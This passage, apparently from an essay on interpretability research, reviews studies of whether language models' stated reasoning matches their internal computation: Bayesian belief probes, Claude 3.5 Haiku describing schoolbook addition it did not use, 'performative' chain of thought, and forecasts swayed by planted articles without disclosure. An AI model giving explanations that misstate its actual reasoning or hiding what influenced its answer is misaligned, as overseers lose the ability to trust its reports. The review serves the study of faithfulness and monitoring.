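Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes. They calculated the correct credences for every possible input and fitted a linear formula that turns activations into credences, much as a probe does. The first process had three hidden states. Its correct credences form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, meaning that the pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The formula recovered this pattern from the network's activations, even when they fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the credences among the inputs before fitting the formula, its outputs collapsed toward a single point.

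The second process had 36 distinct sets of correct credences, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations of different inputs were. Distances between the correct credences explained 95 percent of the variation, while distances between the next-token predictions explained 31 percent. The network had therefore encoded the Bayesian posterior, including parts it didn't need to predict the next token. They note that they did not test whether the network uses this information to update.

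Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, also require that a network can't succeed by memorizing. In one task, the network must infer a random pairing of two sets of items from examples. With ten items in each set, there are 3.6 million possible pairings. According to their follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), the networks' uncertainty was on average within 0.1 bits of the correct value.

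A transformer can reach the right credence without following the textbook rule, conditionalization. That rule updates on one token at a time, starting from the previous posterior, whereas a transformer's attention reads all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer network does this. Its attention step starts from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, based on what that token would justify on its own. Older tokens count for less; in one network, a token's weight was multiplied by about 0.55 with each step back, as the theory predicted. The sum ignores how the tokens bear on each other, so it differs from the correct posterior, but the network's next step brings it close. If such a network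 could talk and said it had revised its credences after every token, it would be describing Bayes' rule instead of its own computation.

### Why large models are harder to check

Shai and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of two or three different tokens, produced by processes with three to five hidden states. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the correct credences can't be calculated and compared with a large model's activations. Shai and colleagues add that the full set of credences would have more dimensions than the activations do, so a language model must compress them if it represents them at all. No one knows which information it would keep.

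Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, avoid the problem by giving large models an artificial task. They prompted six unmodified open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed most of these processes for the study, so the processes are unlikely to appear in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, a linear probe at the best layer explained 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the correct credences about the hidden states.

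The researchers then changed the activations at the last ten letters to encode the credences that a different sequence would have justified. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions moved to what the new credences implied. Inserting random credences did not produce those predictions. This is much better evidence than a probe reading alone, because it shows that changing the part of the activations the probe reads also changes the output.

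The experiment still leaves some doubt about what that part represents. The probabilities for the next letter follow from the credences about the hidden states, so the intervention might have worked by changing only the next-letter probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also changed the credences in ways that kept those probabilities fixed. This affected the activations in later layers, but they leave open whether it affects later predictions. They had also chosen processes that models can learn to predict well. The experiment shows that some large models can track a Bayesian posterior about a string of letters, but not that they do so for a diagnosis or an election.

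### Adding one way and explaining another

Language models, unlike these small networks, can describe how they reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, such as 36 and 59, and compared the computation with the model's own description. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and the other to compute its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

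The model's explanation is arithmetically correct and convincing, but it doesn't describe how the model computed the answer. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves with general theories. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of schoolbook addition but probably none of the model's own method, which it acquired by learning to predict text.

In the addition study, Claude explained its method after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. If Claude had first written out the columns and the carried digit, it might have used them. The study therefore doesn't show whether a chain of thought written before the answer is faithful.

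### Answers that a probe can read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied reasoning that comes before the answer. They asked two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, multiple-choice questions and tried to predict each model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning. They used three methods:

- A probe read the activations up to that point. The researchers had trained it to predict which option the model would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct.
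- Forced answering made the model choose at once.
- A monitor, another language model, read only the text so far. It named an option if the text showed that the model had settled on one, and otherwise answered "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

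Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable in the model's activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning lagged behind its activations even on the hard science questions. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, answers to the same exam questions were less readable at the start, probably because these models had learned fewer of them.

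Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. In one case, the model had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave one option a probability above 90 percent before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

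"Theater" may be too strong a word for this. A person who is 90 percent sure of an answer may reasonably check the alternatives before committing, and the monitor would record "N/A" until she had finished. The written reasoning would mislead a reader if it suggested that the checking produced the answer, because for easy questions it usually didn't. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97 percent of the model's accuracy on the exam questions, and the model generated 68 percent less text.

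### Whether written reconsiderations mark a change of mind

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, have made a mistake or have just realized something. These remarks are honest reports of an update if they track internal changes. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to label such remarks in DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions. They then separated out the 215 of the 522 responses in which the probe stayed at 90 percent or more throughout.

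Those steadily confident responses contained 2.0 such remarks per 100 steps of reasoning, and the others contained 4.5. The first rate is nearly half the second, a much smaller difference than is implied by the paper's summary, which states that the remarks occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The second group may also include responses in which the probe stayed near 60 percent throughout, with no large shift.

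The timing of these remarks is even less clear. The researchers defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between two steps, and looked for remarks such as "wait" within ten steps of it. For DeepSeek-R1 on exam questions, the remarks were about twice as common after a shift as at other times, which is consistent with the model changing its mind first and writing about it afterward. This pattern disappeared on science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the remarks tended to come before the shifts, which suggests that writing "wait" may have led the model to change its answer. The results varied substantially with the window length and threshold.

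A remark such as "wait, let me reconsider" could be compatible with faithful reasoning whether it comes before the change of mind and contributes to it, or comes afterward and reports it. A reader can't tell from the remark which of these happened, or whether anything changed inside the model at all.

### Forecasts with an article removed

The questions in *Reasoning Theater* have fixed answers, and most don't involve weighing new evidence. The forecasts that Sarfati and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary belief updating. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a set of news articles, predicts the answer to an open question about a future event, and outputs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

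Their removal experiment, mentioned at the start, covered 354 questions. They ran the model three times on each version of a prompt, with all its articles or with one missing, and averaged the stated probabilities. Removing an article moved the average by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of these, or 23 percent, the reasoning changed no more than it did between reruns of the same prompt. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the size of the probability shift and the amount of change in the text was only 0.22.

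Chance may explain part of the 23 percent, because an average of three stated probabilities can move without any change in the prompt. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.065, the difference between two such averages would exceed 0.05 about 35 percent of the time, which is also the share of removals that passed the threshold. If an article had no influence, removing it should not change the model's reasoning. The measure of change in the text is also crude. It compares words and strings of characters, so it might barely register a single new sentence that explains the whole shift.

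In a second test, Sarfati and colleagues added an article instead of removing one. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write a misleading article for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2 percent of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7 percent. On only 12 questions, it adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in any of its three runs, which is 2.9 percent of the questions on which the article influenced it.

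The figures of 23 and 2.9 percent don't measure the same thing. A model can cite an article in its prompt, but nothing leads it to mention one that is missing. The second test also counts any mention as disclosure, though Young's results with the Stanford professor's hint suggest that models can mention a source without presenting it as the reason for their answer. Still, this model rarely failed to disclose the influence of planted evidence, which matters to anyone worried that a false document could sway a forecast unnoticed.

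### What the probe added

Sarfati and colleagues then checked whether a probe trained to predict right answers detects the shifts that the reasoning leaves out. Across all 1,792 removals and additions, the change in the probe's reading correlated with the change in the stated probability (rank correlation 0.57), and the two moved in the same direction in 84 percent of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, they still moved in the same direction 78.5 percent of the time.

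The 0.22 for the text covers only the 1,303 removals, so it isn't directly comparable with the probe's 0.57. If planted articles caused larger shifts than removals did, that alone could have raised the probe's correlation.

The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which suggests that the model was hiding something, but an omission may be neither deliberate nor important. Random variation could also produce some of the agreement. If a run ends with unusually high confidence by chance, the activations and the stated probability may both reflect that, regardless of which articles were in the prompt. The probe would then read the state of that run correctly without showing that the missing article caused the high confidence.

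Sarfati and colleagues matched cases by how much the stated probability had changed, then compared those in which the reasoning had also changed with those in which it had not. The probe moved by 0.088 on average when the reasoning changed and by 0.065 when it stayed the same. They infer that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. But the probe should also move less in the cases with unchanged reasoning if more of their changes in stated probability were accidents of sampling the final number.

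### Forecasts made before the reasoning

To find out how much the reasoning contributes to a forecast, Sarfati and colleagues used forced answering on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They compared its immediate answers with its answers after reasoning, running it ten times each way on every question.

The model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on the main test set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of news questions from another source. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 percent of the main questions, and on 64 and 56 percent of the questions in the two news sets. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4 percent of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72 percent.

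Most of the updating seems to happen while the model reads the articles. For most questions, the chain of thought reaches the same answer the model would have given without it, even when it goes through the evidence piece by piece. It mainly changes how firmly the model favors one answer. On about two-thirds of questions, it raised the probability of the answer the model already favored.

This may depend as much on the task as on the model. Hard science problems often have intermediate results that a model can write down and use, and DeepSeek-R1 began near chance on them and improved as it wrote. Forecasting from a fixed set of articles involves less calculation. But the answer did change on a third of the main questions, so nobody can dismiss the reasoning behind a particular forecast without checking it.

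### Turning activations into words

A probe reduces the activations to one number, so an auditor can't tell from it what the model was doing. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe the computation in words, using the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues developed earlier in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would change the last layer's activations on average, and then finds the words that the change would make the model more likely to write.

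Their system, VERITAS, works as follows:

1. The researchers take pairs of chains of thought about the same question, one that other people have labeled faithful and one labeled unfaithful.
2. They average the difference in activations between the two, separately for each layer and each fifth of the text.
3. The lens finds the words that best match these differences. In one dataset, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" marked the faithful examples.
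4. For a new chain of thought, they measure how strongly the activations point toward these words, where in the network they do so, and how this changes as the text goes on. A simple classifier then judges whether the reasoning is faithful.

VERITAS's score is the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful examples, so guessing would give 0.50. Over five datasets, it scored 0.75 with activations from one model and 0.74 with those from another. Its scores ranged from 0.88 on reasoning influenced by planted hints to 0.62 on biomedical questions. The best competing methods scored 0.66 and 0.64 over the five datasets.

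Most of the activations Wang and colleagues studied came from models that read the reasoning, not the models that produced it. They gave the finished texts to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and recorded those models' activations as they read. This method can pick up signs of unfaithfulness in the text that a human reader might miss, but it can't show what the original model computed and left out of its stated reasoning.

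The labels also limit the result. With planted hints, reasoning counts as "faithful" if it acknowledges the hint, and in the other datasets expert annotators judged whether it was faithful. The classifier learns to reproduce these labels, including any mistakes.

### What a correctness probe may be reading

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly could be detecting how hard the question is rather than how confident the model is. When Sarfati and colleagues read their probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probes already scored a right answer higher than a wrong one about 76 percent of the time. Their final probe, which reads activations late in the reasoning, did no better. This could mean that the model forecasts early whether it will be right, or that the probes recognize easy questions.

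In the study, one likely sign of an easy question is that the articles include the correct answer. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when they did and 26 to 33 percent when they didn't. Assuming typical rates of 90 and 30 percent, and given the model's overall accuracy of about 37 percent, a detector that used only whether the answer was in the articles would rank a right answer above a wrong one 63 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That 13-point advantage over guessing is about half of the probe's, and other signs of difficulty could add to it.

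Comparing several runs on the same question can separate belief from difficulty. The difficulty is then constant, so a probe that measures only difficulty can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The removal experiment partly controls for difficulty by comparing readings for the same question, but removing an article that contains the answer also makes the question harder.

The probe in *Reasoning Theater* is less open to this objection because it predicts which option the model will choose, and knowing that a question is easy doesn't reveal whether the answer is B or C. But on easy questions the model usually chooses the correct option, so the probe might be detecting knowledge that the model has yet to apply rather than a choice it has already made. Cases where the model goes on to choose a wrong answer could distinguish between the two.

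A probe can also pick up what the model has already written. Sarfati and colleagues repeated their calibration test on two other models and then excluded runs in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe still ranked answers clearly better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was no longer statistically significant, though only 423 runs remained.

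### Information that the model may not use

A probe may correctly measure a quantity that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Agarwal and colleagues gave language models a few words labeled "positive" or "negative" and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian would be after seeing them. In four of the five models they tested, one direction in the last layer tracked this uncertainty, with rank correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80. In the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the correlation was 0.03.

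Agarwal and colleagues then removed the direction corresponding to uncertainty from the activations of Pythia-410M, the smallest of the four models. After this, the activations no longer tracked uncertainty, whereas removing a random direction did not have this effect. Yet the model's Bayesian-like behavior did not get worse in proportion. The researchers conclude that the direction is useful for reading the model's uncertainty, but that the model doesn't depend on it alone.

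In Balcells and colleagues' experiments with letter sequences, a probe trained on the model's activations predicted the next letter better than the model itself did in most cases. Qwen3.5-9B's own predictions were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal forecaster who sees only the last three to five letters. If the probe's reading counts as the model's belief, the model often doesn't act on everything it believes. One could equally say that the extra information isn't a belief, because it doesn't guide what the model does. Which description is right depends on whether credences are inner states or summaries of behavior, an old dispute that a more accurate probe won't settle.

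The best available way to check whether a model uses the information a probe reads is to change the activations along the probe's direction. If the answer changes as predicted, the model probably uses that information. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar when they copied activations between runs and saw the stated confidence fall. The evidence for the probes in the forecasting study and in *Reasoning Theater* is mainly correlational. Forced answering supports both, but it changes the text rather than the activations that the probes read.

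A failure to find or change a belief is harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Theater*, probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, but probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded on the same models. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves their second task perfectly, although the correct credences can't be calculated from its activations with a linear formula. When Balcells and colleagues inserted new credences in the early layers, later layers often erased the change and restored the original prediction. Removing information from one place may also have little effect because the model holds copies elsewhere, as Agarwal and colleagues suspect of Pythia.
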